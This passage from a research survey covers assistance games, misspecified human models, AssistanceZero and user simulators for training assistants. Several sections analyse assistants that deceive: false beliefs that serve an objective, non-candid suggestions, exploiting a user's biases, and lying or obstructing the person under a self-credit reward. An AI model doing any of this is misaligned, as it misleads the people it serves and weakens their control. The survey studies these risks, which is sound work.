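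In this game, the assistant hides too much when it underestimates her rationality. If it assumes a perfectly rational person chooses at random, it hides four products instead of one, and she earns 1.21 instead of 1.35. With the manual page, the assistant hid too much when it overestimated her rationality. A designer who isn't sure about β therefore can't avoid this error by always guessing high or always guessing low.

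The simulation is less informative about hiding information on its own. The person can't choose a hidden product, so hiding one also removes an option. At β = 0.01, almost all of the benefit comes from removing options, since she barely uses what she sees.

### Whether the person knows the assistant's policy

Emmons and colleagues use the term "interference" instead of "deception" because a person who knows the assistant's policy can keep calibrated beliefs even when the assistant hides things. She treats the assistant as part of her environment and uses Bayes' rule to work out how likely each state is. If the assistant changes its policy between games, she also needs to know how it chooses each new policy. If she is unsure of the policy, she can start from probabilities over possible policies, and her beliefs will be calibrated if those probabilities are.

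But calibration doesn't protect the person from the assistant's mistakes. If her β is 0.3, she can know exactly why she received the summary, believe nothing false, and still lose 0.33.

The same actions can mislead her if she doesn't know the policy. For example, a third of the versions missing from the filtered list of CUDA versions are available, but the assistant removed them because they wouldn't work with her software. If she knows about the filter, she gives each missing version a one-in-three chance of being available, but if she thinks the list is complete, she is sure that none of them is. This mistake doesn't hurt her in the game, because she still installs a version that works. It could matter later if she tells a colleague with different software that a version doesn't exist. In that case the assistant has caused a false belief because doing so served its objective, which is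 deception as defined at the start.

One test that separates these cases from ordinary lies is whether the assistant's conduct would still work if the person knew about it. The filtered list and the summary would work just as well. Even the disguised node would work if some of the GPU nodes on display were real, because she would still have reason to pick the type she prefers. But the lie that gets a habitually late person onto the 8:20 train would stop working, because she would subtract the ten minutes if she knew the assistant had added them to the time.

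An assistant that shares her goal therefore loses nothing by explaining its filters and summaries in advance. But in these games it has no reason to explain them unless her false beliefs would harm her in a way that the designer has included in the reward.

Her ignorance can also make it pointless for the assistant to warn her. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) describes a warehouse robot about to grab an item from a high shelf at speed. Its sensors may show that a bracket is failing, which the operator can't see. The grab is worth 430 to her if the shelf is sound and −840 if it isn't, and she thinks there is a 30% chance that it isn't. The robot can go ahead, or it can ask her first, which lowers the payoff by 100 but lets her stop it.

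If she knows that the robot asks only when it has found a fault, she stops it whenever it asks. But if she doesn't take the question as a warning, she relies on her own 30% estimate of a fault. The grab then looks worth 49 on average to her, so she would let the robot proceed. A robot that predicts this correctly doesn't ask, and the shelf collapses. This can happen whenever she puts the chance of a fault at 34% or less. The robot's silence leaves her as uninformed as interference would, but it doesn't count as interference because asking lowers the payoff.

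A wrong model of the operator makes this worse. If the robot thinks she would ignore a warning that she would in fact have understood, it stays silent, and the result is −840 instead of −100. If it expects her to understand and she ignores the warning, it loses only the 100 for asking.

Tong shows two ways she could come to distrust the grab over repeated rounds. She could learn from accidents, since a faulty shelf leads to a collapse or a dropped item 90% of the time and a sound one never does. Or the robot could ask even though she will ignore it this time, so that she takes the risk seriously in the next round. In this example, asking saves little time, because a single grab from a faulty shelf would usually convince her too. Asking saves more time when the outcomes are harder to interpret, but it works only if she already knows that the robot asks if and only if it has found a fault.

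## Experiments on how a wrong human model distorts what is inferred

Most experiments on wrong human models test only whether a wrong model leads to a wrong belief about θ. They mostly don't measure deception, and in several of them the learner only watches, so it couldn't steer anyone. But an assistant decides what to ask, show and suggest based on what it thinks the person wants, so the size and direction of these errors matter.

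### Options she never considered

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) describes a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts in flashy packaging. The shop also has a cheaper pack with more peanuts, but she doesn't notice it because its packaging is dull. A robot that assumes she compared the two will conclude that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

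The robot is wrong about the human's choice set, the options she was choosing from. A Boltzmann model compares the option she picks with everything else in that set, so a robot with the wrong set compares her choice with the wrong alternatives.

Freedman and colleagues simulated a person who shows a robot a route through a 20-by-20 grid containing lava. She shows the best route in her set, and the robot infers θ from it twice, once assuming her real set and once assuming a wrong one. Regret is the true reward the robot loses by acting on the second inference instead of the first. Reaching the goal is worth 2. For each kind of mistake, they drew six random pairs of sets in each of four grids.

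| Where the best route is | The robot's mistake about her set | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| In both sets | Leaves out some of her options | 0.04 |
| In both sets | Adds options she doesn't have | −0.04 |
| In both sets | Does both | −0.001 |
| Only in the robot's set | Adds options she doesn't have | 0.23 |
| Only in the robot's set | Does both | 2.06 |

The median regret was zero in every row, so a wrong set often made no difference to what the robot did. The first two rows mirror each other because swapping the two sets turns one mistake into the other and a loss into an equal gain. Freedman and colleagues prove that the average regret is exactly zero if she would choose the same route from either set and each pair of sets is as likely to occur one way round as the other. The second condition fails when a designer's mistakes all go the same way, so the average regret may not be zero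 in that case.

In the last row, regret reached 24.7 in the worst case. The route she shows in this row can be the worst one in the robot's set. In one example, she has only two routes, both bad, and picks the one with slightly less lava. Every other route in the robot's set is shorter and has less lava, so the robot concludes that she wants a long walk through as much lava as possible.

Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers should err toward a large set of options, which makes this worst case less likely. But a large set is risky when people overlook the best option, as in the paper's most realistic example. The person considers only routes that end at the goal, since "goal" sounds like the end of a journey. The robot's set has one more route, which avoids the lava altogether, and that addition leads to a regret of 0.67. The robot in the peanut example also made its mistake by adding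 an option.

An assistant causes this mistake itself if it leaves an option off a menu and then interprets the human's order as if she had seen that option, as with the coffee machine on the high shelf.

### How much damage a small error can do

No human model will be perfect, so it matters whether a nearly correct one is good enough. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, study a learner that picks the θ under which its human model makes the observed behavior most likely. They measure the model's error by the KL divergence between the human's actual behavior and the behavior the model predicts.

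Hong and colleagues first show that a tiny error in the model of the human can cause a large error in the inferred θ. Suppose a person sets a dial anywhere between 0 and 1, and prefers low settings if θ is near 0 and high settings if θ is near 1. She is Boltzmann-rational, except that if θ is below 0.001, she is strongly drawn to a tiny interval at the top of the dial. If the interval is narrow enough, this quirk hardly changes her overall behavior, so a model that leaves it out is almost perfect. But if the learner's only observation is a setting of 1, it infers that θ is near 1 when θ is actually near 0. Hong and colleagues prove that for any task with continuous actions, any set of observations and any error in the model, however small, there is a possible person for whom the squared error in θ is more than half the largest possible.

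They don't expect to meet this person. Her quirk has to fall on exactly the actions that the learner happened to see. Their second result rules her out by assuming that the probability of each action is strongly log-concave in θ. Roughly, if raising θ has made an action less attractive, raising it further can't make the action attractive again. The expected squared error in θ is then at most

(2 / c) × D,

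where D is the divergence at the true θ, averaged over the situations she gets into, and c measures how sharply the model distinguishes one θ from another. With plenty of data, the reason is simple. The wrong θ that the learner settles on can fit her behavior better than the true θ does, but only by D at most. Log-concavity means that the fit worsens by at least c/2 times the squared distance from the best-fitting θ. The true θ therefore can't be far away.

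Ordinary behavior can break the assumption. On a small grid, Hong and colleagues found a case where going up is best if θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. The bound can also be very loose. For a person who misjudges how the world responds to her actions, they show that D is at most

2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward) / (1 − γ)²

times her error about the probabilities. With the five actions, reward of 3 and discount factor of 0.98 in their own grids, that factor is 75,000. And the bound covers only the error in θ. Some environments turn a small disagreement about θ into a large loss.

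Assuming the wrong β is a common and fairly mild mistake. A Boltzmann-rational person's choices depend only on β times the reward, so a learner that assumes a β of 1 when hers is 0.3 will infer a reward 0.3 times the real one. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes this point, which holds if the learner's range of possible rewards includes the rescaled one. The learner still ranks her options correctly, but it goes wrong when it weighs the shrunken reward against something it measured separately, such as the minutes a question would take her. In the kitchen, the right drink was always worth 1, so the assistant couldn't rescale the reward, and a wrong β distorted its confidence instead.

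The experiments by Hong and colleagues are more encouraging than their bounds. In three grids, θ was the reward for reaching a distant goal, and the simulated people underestimated the chance of slipping or cared too little about later rewards. In Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, θ was the position of the landing pad, and the simulated people misjudged the engines or hadn't finished learning to play. In all of these experiments, smaller errors in the human model were associated with smaller errors in the inferred θ.

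Hong and colleagues also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander and trained a model to imitate them. The players tended to crash before they had moved far enough sideways, because they didn't allow properly for gravity. When the researchers shifted the learner's human model step by step from a near-perfect player to the imitation, the error in θ shrank. But each step moved the model directly toward the right one. A designer who doesn't know the right model can't choose steps this way, and a model that is better by one measure can be worse by another.

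### Reading a person as a teacher

A robot knows that it may walk on pavement and wants to learn whether it may walk on grass. It watches a person take the pavement. If she is just walking somewhere, she would have taken the pavement half the time even if grass were allowed, so a robot that was 50% sure that grass is forbidden is now 67% sure. If she is teaching, the robot can be certain that grass is forbidden, because she would have walked on the grass if it were allowed, to show the robot that it was.

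Taking a teacher's actions literally is a safer mistake than looking for lessons in the actions of someone who isn't teaching, as Smitha Milli and Anca Dragan prove in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*. Let H₀ be a person who isn't teaching and R₀ the robot that responds best to her. H₁ is a person who teaches R₀, and R₁ is the robot that responds best to H₁. U is the payoff that both players share. The proof has three steps:

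- U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀), because R₁ is the best response to H₁.
- U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀), because H₁ does at least as well with R₀ as H₀ does.
- U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁), because R₀ is the best response to H₀.

For the two mismatched pairs, U(H₁, R₀) is at least as large as U(H₀, R₁). The proof allows the person to be irrational in many ways, as long as she does no worse by teaching, but it requires each robot to respond perfectly to the person it assumes.

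Milli and Dragan tested this on data from an earlier experiment in which 60 people recruited online moved across a grid toward a goal worth 10 points. Tiles came in three colors, and each color was either safe or carried a 2-point penalty, which makes eight possible reward functions. Some participants earned points only for their own moves. Others also earned whatever a second person would score after watching them, so they had a reason to teach. The teaching group visited more of the safe colors and sometimes looped over safe tiles several times.

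As the proof predicts, the robot did significantly worse when it wrongly assumed people were teaching than when it took people who were teaching literally. With people who were trying to teach, the literal robot did slightly better than the robot that assumed teaching. Theory predicts the opposite, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

Part of the explanation is that people vary. The teaching model was the better fit for only 70% of the participants who had a reason to teach. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population with this mixture, the accuracy of the robot that expected to be taught fell by about ten percentage points, to 90%, while the literal robot was hardly affected. That was still higher than the literal robot's accuracy in the simulation, so real teachers must also have departed from the model in other ways that nobody has identified.

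Giving the robot a human model that predicted the teachers much better, a blend of the two kinds of behavior, didn't improve its guesses. Milli and Dragan show with a small example that a more predictive model can even infer worse. In kitchen terms, an assistant has records of nine people. Three wanted coffee, of whom two reached for the machine and one for a mug. Six wanted tea, of whom four reached for the kettle and two for a mug. Two models agree about coffee drinkers but differ about tea drinkers:

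| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a tea drinker reaches for the kettle | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Chance that a tea drinker reaches for a mug | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Probability of tea after seeing her reach for a mug, from an even prior | 50% | 67% |
| Probability it gives to all nine people's real wishes | 12.5% | 14.8% |

Model 1 matches the records exactly and assigns them four times the probability that Model 2 does. But two of the three people who reached for a mug wanted tea, and Model 2's estimate of that fraction is closer.

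The example works because the prior is wrong too. The assistant assumes that coffee and tea are equally popular, when twice as many people in the records wanted tea. Model 2's mistake happens to cancel this one. With the correct prior, Model 1 would also give tea 67% and would infer better overall. A designer who corrects only one of two mistakes can therefore make the assistant's inferences worse than if neither were corrected. This is compatible with the bound from Hong and colleagues, which limits the error in θ but doesn't guarantee that each improvement to the model reduces it.

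### When the literal robot can't be corrected

Elle Lazarski and Jaime Fernández Fisac reply to this argument in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*. In the block game described earlier, a literal robot that initially assigns the tall shape a probability above 2/3 will build it whatever the person does. They argue that a robot that expects the person to teach it gives her more control over the result, regardless of how accurate its model of her is.

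A calculation for the block game shows that both papers can be right. The robot starts 75% sure that the human wants the tall shape, and nobody makes mistakes. The table gives the chance that she gets the shape she wants.

| Robot | Person | If she wants wide | If she wants tall | Average if 25% want wide | Average if 50% want wide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literal | Not teaching | 0% | 100% | 75% | 50% |
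| Literal | Teaching | 0% | 100% | 75% | 50% |
| Expects lessons | Not teaching | 100% | 50% | 62.5% | 75% |
| Expects lessons | Teaching | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

If the robot's prior is correct and 25% of people want the wide shape, the averages follow the order that Milli and Dragan proved. The literal robot is the safer choice, although it does so by ignoring the minority who want the wide shape. If half of people want the wide shape, the robot's prior is wrong and the order changes. A robot that expects lessons from people who aren't teaching now averages 75%, against 50% for a robot that takes teachers literally. The proof no longer applies because a robot with the wrong prior isn't giving its best response to anyone. In this game, the order changes when more than a third of people want the wide shape.

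The drawback of this extra control is that a single block can overturn the robot's initial belief only if the robot assumes that people are very rational. Lazarski and Fisac give formulas for working out the required β, with each block worth 1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong. In the version they plot, a robot that initially gives the wide shape a 25% probability needs to assume a β of about 1.7. At 10% it needs about 10. At 1% it needs about 270, which describes someone who almost never makes even a trivial mistake, so the robot would treat a slip of the hand as an instruction.

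Their proof also covers only games in which the human can signal every goal without giving up any reward, and their tests had no human participants. The only human data in this dispute favor the literal robot. The case for the other robot is strongest when the designer has little confidence in the prior and users know the robot is watching for signals.

### People who misunderstand their surroundings

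A person can also be wrong about the world. *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning* (Shaheen, West and Zhang, 2026) reports a randomized experiment on this with 211 participants, most of them students at Arizona State University. Participants helped a character called Elfie plan a route past holes to a cookie. The best route runs straight along the edges of the holes if the ground is stable, but keeps away from them if it is slippery, because Elfie might slide in.

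Each participant saw maps of either grass or ice and then received one of two messages at random. One said that the ground was stable and the edges were safe, and the other said that the ground was slippery and the edges were dangerous. Everyone had the same goal, and nobody saw Elfie walk a planned route, so participants couldn't correct their beliefs from experience. They rated the risk of slipping and then gave three kinds of feedback: choosing between two routes, dragging a route to correct it, and placing obstacles to make Elfie plan again.

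The message changed what people believed, and those who believed the edges were safer gave feedback that favored the shorter routes. Through its effect on measured belief, the "safe" message moved feedback toward those routes by 0.59 standard deviations on grass and 0.33 on ice. The message had a further effect of 0.48 on grass and 0.66 on ice that the measured belief didn't account for, perhaps because some participants simply went along with the message or because a single question about slipping captured their beliefs poorly. The pattern was similar for all three kinds of feedback, so switching from ratings to corrections wouldn't have removed the problem.

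Shaheen and colleagues didn't run a learner on this feedback. But a learner that knows the ground is stable, and assumes the participants know it too, would probably conclude that those who feared slipping enjoy long walks or hate being near holes.

This experiment comes as close to steering as any of them. A few sentences that described the world, without mentioning what anyone should want, shifted people's feedback by about one standard deviation in total. An assistant that talks to its user can also send such messages. If its model of the user leaves out her beliefs, it will treat the effect of its own words as evidence about θ.

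Shaheen and colleagues think working together could correct such misunderstandings in an assistance game, but doubt it always would. A cautious person may never let the assistant try the step she fears, and so never find out that it was safe.

### Inferring her biases as well as her goal

A designer can give the assistant several human models, rather than one fixed model, and let it work out which one fits. De Peuter and Kaski (2022), in *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems*, built an assistant that starts with probabilities over both a person's goal and her biases, and updates the two together. It mainly suggests actions, in the form "have you considered doing this?" The person first picks her own action, then decides whether to switch to the suggested one.

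In one simulation, an assistant helped simulated people plan a day trip from 100 possible sights. About half of the people had an anchoring bias and refused to add any sight more than 500 meters from their current route. After 11 interactions, an assistant that inferred whether each person had this bias did significantly better than one that assumed nobody had it, and also better than one that assumed everybody did.

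In another, the person manages the stock of three products and may be too optimistic or too pessimistic about demand. The average rewards over 20 runs were:

| Who decides | Reward |
|---|---|
| The person alone | 123.7 |
| An assistant that watches her, infers her goal and biases, then takes over | 165.6 |
| The person, with advice from the assistant | 185.5 |
| An automatic system that knows her true goal | 187.6 |

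Advice recovered nearly all of the possible gain. De Peuter and Kaski attribute much of the advantage of advice to the person's freedom to reject it, since bad advice does no harm if she ignores it. That protection disappears if her bias makes her accept bad advice.

This is possible even though behavior alone can't separate biases from goals, because the designer supplied a short list of biases and a definite form for the goal. The simulated people also came from the same family of models that the assistant used to interpret them. De Peuter and Kaski didn't test what happens when that family is wrong, and they consider a perfect model of a human unlikely. They also warn that an assistant with a very accurate model could exploit a person's biases to weaken her control. Even an assistant that shares her goal might exploit them. For example, if she refuses any sight more than 500 meters away,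 it could recommend a dull sight halfway to a farther one, then suggest dropping the dull sight once she has accepted the farther one.

Dieckow and Murena (2026), in *Suggestion-Based Assistance of Suboptimal Users in Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, look at what an assistant should suggest to someone who often ignores it. Here the assistant knows the goal and has to learn how she acts and how often she accepts a suggestion. In their example, going left is worth 0.5 for certain. Going right leads to a second choice, where right is worth 1 and left is worth −1. Left to herself, she goes left and gets 0.5, but if she ever reached the second choice she would pick at random. If the assistant always suggests the best action and she accepts with probability α, she gets

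(1 − α)/2 + α²

on average. This is less than 0.5 whenever α is between 0 and 1/2. At α = 0.25, for example, she gets 0.44, so correct advice leaves her worse off than no advice. An assistant that knows how she behaves does better to suggest going left. Dieckow and Murena prove that suggestions chosen this way never leave her worse off than she would be alone.

Such suggestions aren't candid, however, because the assistant recommends left although it knows that right, followed by right, is best. If she takes a suggestion to mean "this is the best thing to do", the assistant has given her a false belief to serve the goal they share. A wrong estimate of α adds to the problem. If she would have accepted 90% of its suggestions, the assistant's caution leaves her with 0.5 when she could have had 0.86. In Dieckow and Murena's simulated grids, the opposite error, overestimating how often she accepts,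 did the most damage. When she accepted 30% of suggestions or fewer, an assistant that learned α and her habits as it went did as well as one that already knew them. Dieckow and Murena haven't yet tested the learning assistant with people.

These methods also tend to assume that the way a person makes decisions stays fixed. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes the same assumption in earlier work on learning from imperfect people. If someone becomes more skilled, or more suspicious of the assistant, none of the assistant's candidate models of that person may fit for long.

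When a person's true bias isn't on the assistant's list, the assistant can mistake the effect of that bias for a preference. Suppose the day-trip assistant gives even odds that a person likes museums and that she has the anchoring bias. Someone who likes museums and isn't anchored turns down a museum 10% of the time, and anyone else always turns down a distant one. If she refuses a museum two kilometers away, the assistant still gives a 35% chance that she likes museums, because anchoring might explain the refusal. If anchoring weren't on its list, it would give only a 9% chance.

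Now suppose that she loves museums but wrongly believes that they all close on Mondays, and today is Monday. She refuses a museum 200 meters away. Anchoring can't explain this, so the assistant's probability that she loves museums drops to 9%, even with anchoring on its list. After she refuses a second nearby museum, it drops to 1%. The assistant could correct her mistake by telling her that the museums are open, but in its model she already knows, so it sees no benefit in telling her.

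## Evidence from an assistant trained at scale with a simulated person

Laidlaw and colleagues trained an assistant to work alongside a person in a building game with more than 10^400 possible goals, whereas earlier assistance games had fewer than 20. Training required a model of the person, so they compared eight simulated people and then tested the assistant with real players.

### The building game

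A person and an assistant build a house together in a simplified version of Minecraft, a video game whose world is made of blocks. The world has 11 × 10 × 10 positions, and each holds one of ten block types, including air. The reward parameter θ is a complete plan of the house. Only the person sees the plan, which appears as a translucent overlay. Both can move, place blocks and break blocks. Each sees what the other does, but they can't talk.

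The shared reward is the drop in the number of block changes still needed to finish the house. A correct change earns 1 and a wrong one loses 1, whoever makes it.

PPO, a standard method of learning by trial and error, did badly here. An assistant that doesn't know the plan usually puts blocks in the wrong place, so it learned to build almost nothing. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore separated working out the goal from deciding what to do. Their method, AssistanceZero, extends AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and Go. A neural network reads the history of the game and produces four outputs:

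- for each position, the probability of each block type in the finished house;
- the probability of each action the person might take next;
- an estimate of the reward still to come;
- a probability for each action the assistant might take.

A tree search then looks ahead by repeatedly picking a promising action for the assistant, drawing a human action from the network's predictions, and scoring both against the predicted house. After each batch of games, training adjusts the network's outputs toward the real plan, the person's real actions, the real rewards and the actions the search favored.

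Working with a simulated person who imitated real players, this assistant built 27% of the house and cut the number of blocks the person placed or broke from 200 to 158. The best PPO assistant built 7%.

The network learns which plans go with which behavior from thousands of houses that the simulated person builds, with no Bayes' rule written into the system. The simulated person is therefore the human model, and any mistake in how she behaves becomes a mistake in how the assistant interprets people.

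### Choosing the simulated person

Laidlaw and colleagues trained two simulated people to maximize reward, one with PPO and the other with AlphaZero. Three more imitated recorded players. The last three used piKL, which runs a tree search for high-reward actions but favors actions to which an imitation model assigns high probability.

They measured fit by cross-entropy, the average negative logarithm of the probability that a model assigned to the player's actual actions. Lower values mean a better fit. They also compared how fast each simulated person built a house alone.

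| Simulated person | Cross-entropy, people alone | Cross-entropy, people with an assistant | House built after 10 minutes | House built after 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-maximizing, PPO | 12.23 | 12.24 | 99% | 100% |
| Reward-maximizing, AlphaZero | 6.85 | 6.52 | 100% | 100% |
| Imitation of people alone | 2.11 | 2.15 | 30% | 58% |
| Imitation of people with an assistant | 2.13 | 2.06 | 40% | 71% |
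| Imitation of both | 1.89 | 1.99 | 41% | 71% |
| piKL, people alone | 2.18 | 2.37 | 66% | 82% |
| piKL, people with an assistant | 2.25 | 2.29 | 74% | 92% |
| piKL, both (chosen) | 1.98 | 2.20 | 75% | 91% |
| Real players | – | – | 80% | 95% |

The PPO model approximates Boltzmann rationality, the standard assumption in this field. If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, its score of 12.23 means it typically gave the player's real action a probability of about 1 in 200,000. A model that spread its probability evenly over the game's 20,000 or so actions would have scored better. The table covers only one level of noise, and a smaller β would have made the errors less extreme. But the result is a reason to doubt assistants that rely on this assumption outside very easy tasks.

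The pure imitation model predicted single actions best but built poorly, because small errors led it into situations that the recordings didn't cover, where it made more errors. The chosen piKL model was slightly less accurate on single actions but built at nearly the human pace.

The model fit less well when an assistant was present, with the typical probability it gave to the player's real action falling from about 1 in 7 to 1 in 9. One possible reason is that piKL plans as though the other player will do nothing. The simulated person doesn't plan to leave a wall for the assistant to finish, or place a block to show it what she wants, although she may copy such habits from the recordings. Milli and Dragan's proof suggests that treating people as non-teachers is the safer mistake. But an assistant's honesty depends heavily on how well it predicts people's reactions to what it does, and the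 model fits less well when there is an assistant to react to.

The data behind the model is also limited to 18 recorded games by five people, four of whom had played Minecraft before. In nine of the games, one experienced player acted as the assistant and was told to help. The model's only data on how people react to an assistant comes from those nine games, so it had little chance to learn how people react to one that misleads them.

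Laidlaw and colleagues then trained an assistant with each simulated person and tested it with all eight, for 100 games per pairing. The assistants trained with piKL models did best, both in how much of the house got built and how much work the person had to do. Those trained with the reward-maximizing models did worst. In most pairings, the assistant saved the person work and at least as much of the house got built. This is some evidence that an assistant can help a person it wasn't trained with. However, six of the eight simulated people were based on the same 18 games, so they may share the same mistakes.

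### The test with real players

Sixteen participants each built the same house five times, once for practice, then alone and with three assistants in varying order. They didn't know which assistant was which. On a five-point scale, they rated the AssistanceZero assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 on average, compared with 4.0 for a human expert and 1.7 for an assistant trained by imitation. They also needed significantly fewer actions with the AssistanceZero assistant than alone.

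Participants were impressed by how the assistant learned from corrections. When it had built walls too high and the player broke one of the extra blocks, it broke the others itself. Nobody had programmed this behavior, which follows from treating the player's action as evidence about the plan.

The imitation assistant stands in for a chat model before RLHF. Laidlaw and colleagues did not train an assistant with RLHF, partly because it is hard to judge whether a single step left deserves a better rating than a step up. The study therefore doesn't compare an assistant that serves the goal with one that seeks approval, the comparison needed for the argument about deception.

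### What the game can reveal about honesty

Laidlaw and colleagues did not measure deception, and the game leaves little room for it. The assistant can't make claims, and the player can see both the blocks and the plan, so it would be hard to make her believe that a wall was finished when it wasn't.

The game allows steering. An assistant unsure how high a wall should be could add a block and see whether the player breaks it. If the block is wrong, the pair loses 1 and gets it back when she removes it, so the only loss comes from the delay. With the discount factor of 0.95 used in training, a correction ten steps later leaves a net loss of 0.40. The reward has no separate term for her effort or annoyance, so a best response to it doesn't take into account that a player who dislikes cleaning up after an assistant might well prefer it to wait. There is no report that the assistant deliberately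 tested the player this way.

During training, the computer scores every block against the real plan, so fooling the simulated person earns no reward in itself. This supports the claim that assistance games remove the reward for winning approval.

With a real player, the assistant still plays its best response to the simulated one. It receives no score, and no signal from the game that its model of her is wrong. If she breaks a block to get a better view, it may conclude that the block doesn't belong in the house.

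The design does give some protection against deliberate rigging. Such rigging requires the assistant's predictions and interpretations to disagree, as in the leading-question example, and AssistanceZero learns both from the same games, so they should roughly agree. They are still separate outputs, however, and a search for high scores could favor actions where they happen to disagree. Training discourages this because the network also learns from the rewards its actions actually earned, but only in games with the simulated person.

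### Rewarding only the assistant's own work

To help the PPO assistant learn, Laidlaw and colleagues also tried rewarding it only for its own blocks. They warn that this "no longer solves the assistance game and could be dangerous", because the assistant might stop the person from acting so that it can act instead.

Suppose ten blocks remain, and the person would place six and the assistant four. With the shared reward, the assistant gets 10. If the reward counts only the assistant's own work, it gets 4, but it could get up to 10 by standing in her way and placing every block itself. It would also gain from her mistakes, earning 1 for each wrong block of hers that it removes. Under the shared reward, her mistake and its repair would cancel out.

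If the two could talk, this reward would give the assistant a reason to lie. If she couldn't see the back wall and asked whether it was finished, the assistant could say yes and then earn the points for placing the remaining blocks itself. Every point would be for real progress toward what she wants, and none would depend on her approval. Scoring an assistant on the true goal therefore isn't enough to remove the incentive to deceive. The assistant also has to get credit for the progress the person makes herself.

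The PPO assistants trained with a reward for their own work showed no sign of obstruction, but they were barely competent. Without further aids, this reward raised the share of the house they built from 2.2% to 3.5%. The AssistanceZero assistant used the shared reward instead.

### A proposal for language models

Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training chat assistants in the same way. Messages take the place of blocks, and θ is a written task description that the user sees but the assistant doesn't. A language model plays the user, perhaps after further training on real conversations. After the conversation, another language model uses the description to judge whether the assistant completed the task. For programming, θ could be a set of tests, some of them hidden from the user.

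If the assistant fooled the simulated user into thinking that broken code worked, the judge or the hidden tests would still give it a low score. This is a real improvement on asking the user for a rating, but errors about people could return in several places:

- **The task description.** If it says "book a trip to the Alps" and leaves out that the user hates being pressured, the judge won't penalize pressure.
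- **The simulated user.** If her answers don't depend on how a question is worded, training gives the assistant no reason to avoid leading questions with people who give way to them.
- **The judge.** A judge that believes an assistant's claim to have checked its work rewards the claim, much as a human rater would.

Hidden tests remove much of the problem with the judge but leave the problem with the simulated user. *LOGIGEN* (2026) reports training customer-service agents with a simulated customer and a reward based on comparing the final state of a database with the correct one, not on anyone's opinion. When the simulated customer behaved very predictably, the agents earned more reward in training but got worse on a separate benchmark. Training with a more varied simulated customer prevented this. The benchmark also used simulated customers, so the damage with real ones could be larger or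 smaller.

### From simulated users to real ones

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, tested something close to the proposal. Each simulated user had a goal that was drawn from a real conversation and hidden from the assistant. Two judge models were given the goal and scored each conversation. The assistants started from the same small language model and differed only in the simulated user they trained with. One simulated user was a language model prompted to play a user, and another was the same model after further training on messages from real users.

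The table gives the judges' average scores out of 100 for new conversations.

| Simulated user in the test | Assistant before this training | Trained with the role-playing model | Trained with the model of real users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-playing model | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
| Model of real users | 60.9 | 72.9 | 82.5 |
| Model of other real users, not used in training | 61.1 | 73.0 | 82.8 |

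Suh and colleagues then had 283 people write blog posts, stories or personal statements with two assistants side by side. The assistant trained with the role-playing model had gained 20 points with that model, but people preferred it to the original only 50.6% of the time, which is no better than chance. They preferred the assistant trained with the model of real users 58.1% of the time.

This agrees with the Minecraft results. In both cases the judge or the computer knew the goal, so the reward was roughly right, and the improvement came from a human model built from human data. But a participant's preference is a form of approval, and a reply that fooled someone would count as a win, so we can't tell from the study whether either assistant was more honest.

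The errors in simulated users tend to make them easier to serve than real people. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play customers in 165 service tasks and compared them with 31 simulated customers. The simulated customers were more cooperative, gave all their information early and rarely pushed back when the agent made a mistake. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) also finds that simulated users are easier to satisfy. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) reports that assistants do worse with more realistic simulated users.

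Users this easygoing could teach an assistant bad habits. If they state everything they want at the start, the assistant gets little practice finding out what a reticent person wants. If they don't object to mistakes, it has little chance to learn what a real objection means.

Training on human data may not fix this in every setting. Zhou and colleagues scored each simulator from 0 to 100 on how closely it resembled real customers. Four models specially trained to imitate users or to sound human scored between 47 and 67, while the best general-purpose model scored 76. Groups of real people scored 93 when compared with one another. A model of how people chat may not accurately represent how they deal with an airline. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) compared 24 simulators on coding and writing tasks and found that mixing simulators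 can help.

Some errors in the human model do little harm. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) built an assistant that guesses what a user might mean by an ambiguous question, simulates the user's replies, and asks for clarification only if the expected benefit exceeds the burden on the user. They tested it with a simulated user who brushed off a fifth of its questions with replies such as "Just go with your best guess." The assistant's model of the user didn't include this behavior, yet it still answered about as accurately as the best alternative or better. The test didn't include users who agree with leading questions, which would give the assistant false information rather than just withhold information from it.

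Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also checked their simulated user against people, who read the conversations and said whether the final answer would have satisfied them. The simulated user agreed with people in 72 of 89 cases, but it accepted 7 of the 15 answers that people rejected. An assistant trained to please this user would often succeed with answers that a real person would reject, so a separate judge is important. The judge in this study agreed with people's preferences in 41 of 57 comparisons.

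Developers also have a practical reason to drop the judge. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) reports that small assistants did better on a benchmark of real users' requests when their reward came directly from the simulated user, and that training them this way took much less computation. The benchmark checks whether replies meet a list of requirements and doesn't check whether the assistant misled anyone. Without a separate judge, an assistant can again earn reward by fooling the simulated user.

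## Evidence from language models trained on human approval

Although RLHF normally rewards approval rather than real success, the evidence from it still bears on assistance games, because Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, treat RLHF as a special case of one. The person's only actions are her choices between pairs of outputs, and the human model is Boltzmann rationality with two options. If s and s′ are complete records of two things the assistant did, and G is the total reward of each, she prefers s with probability

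P(s ≻ s′) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(G(s) − G(s′)))).

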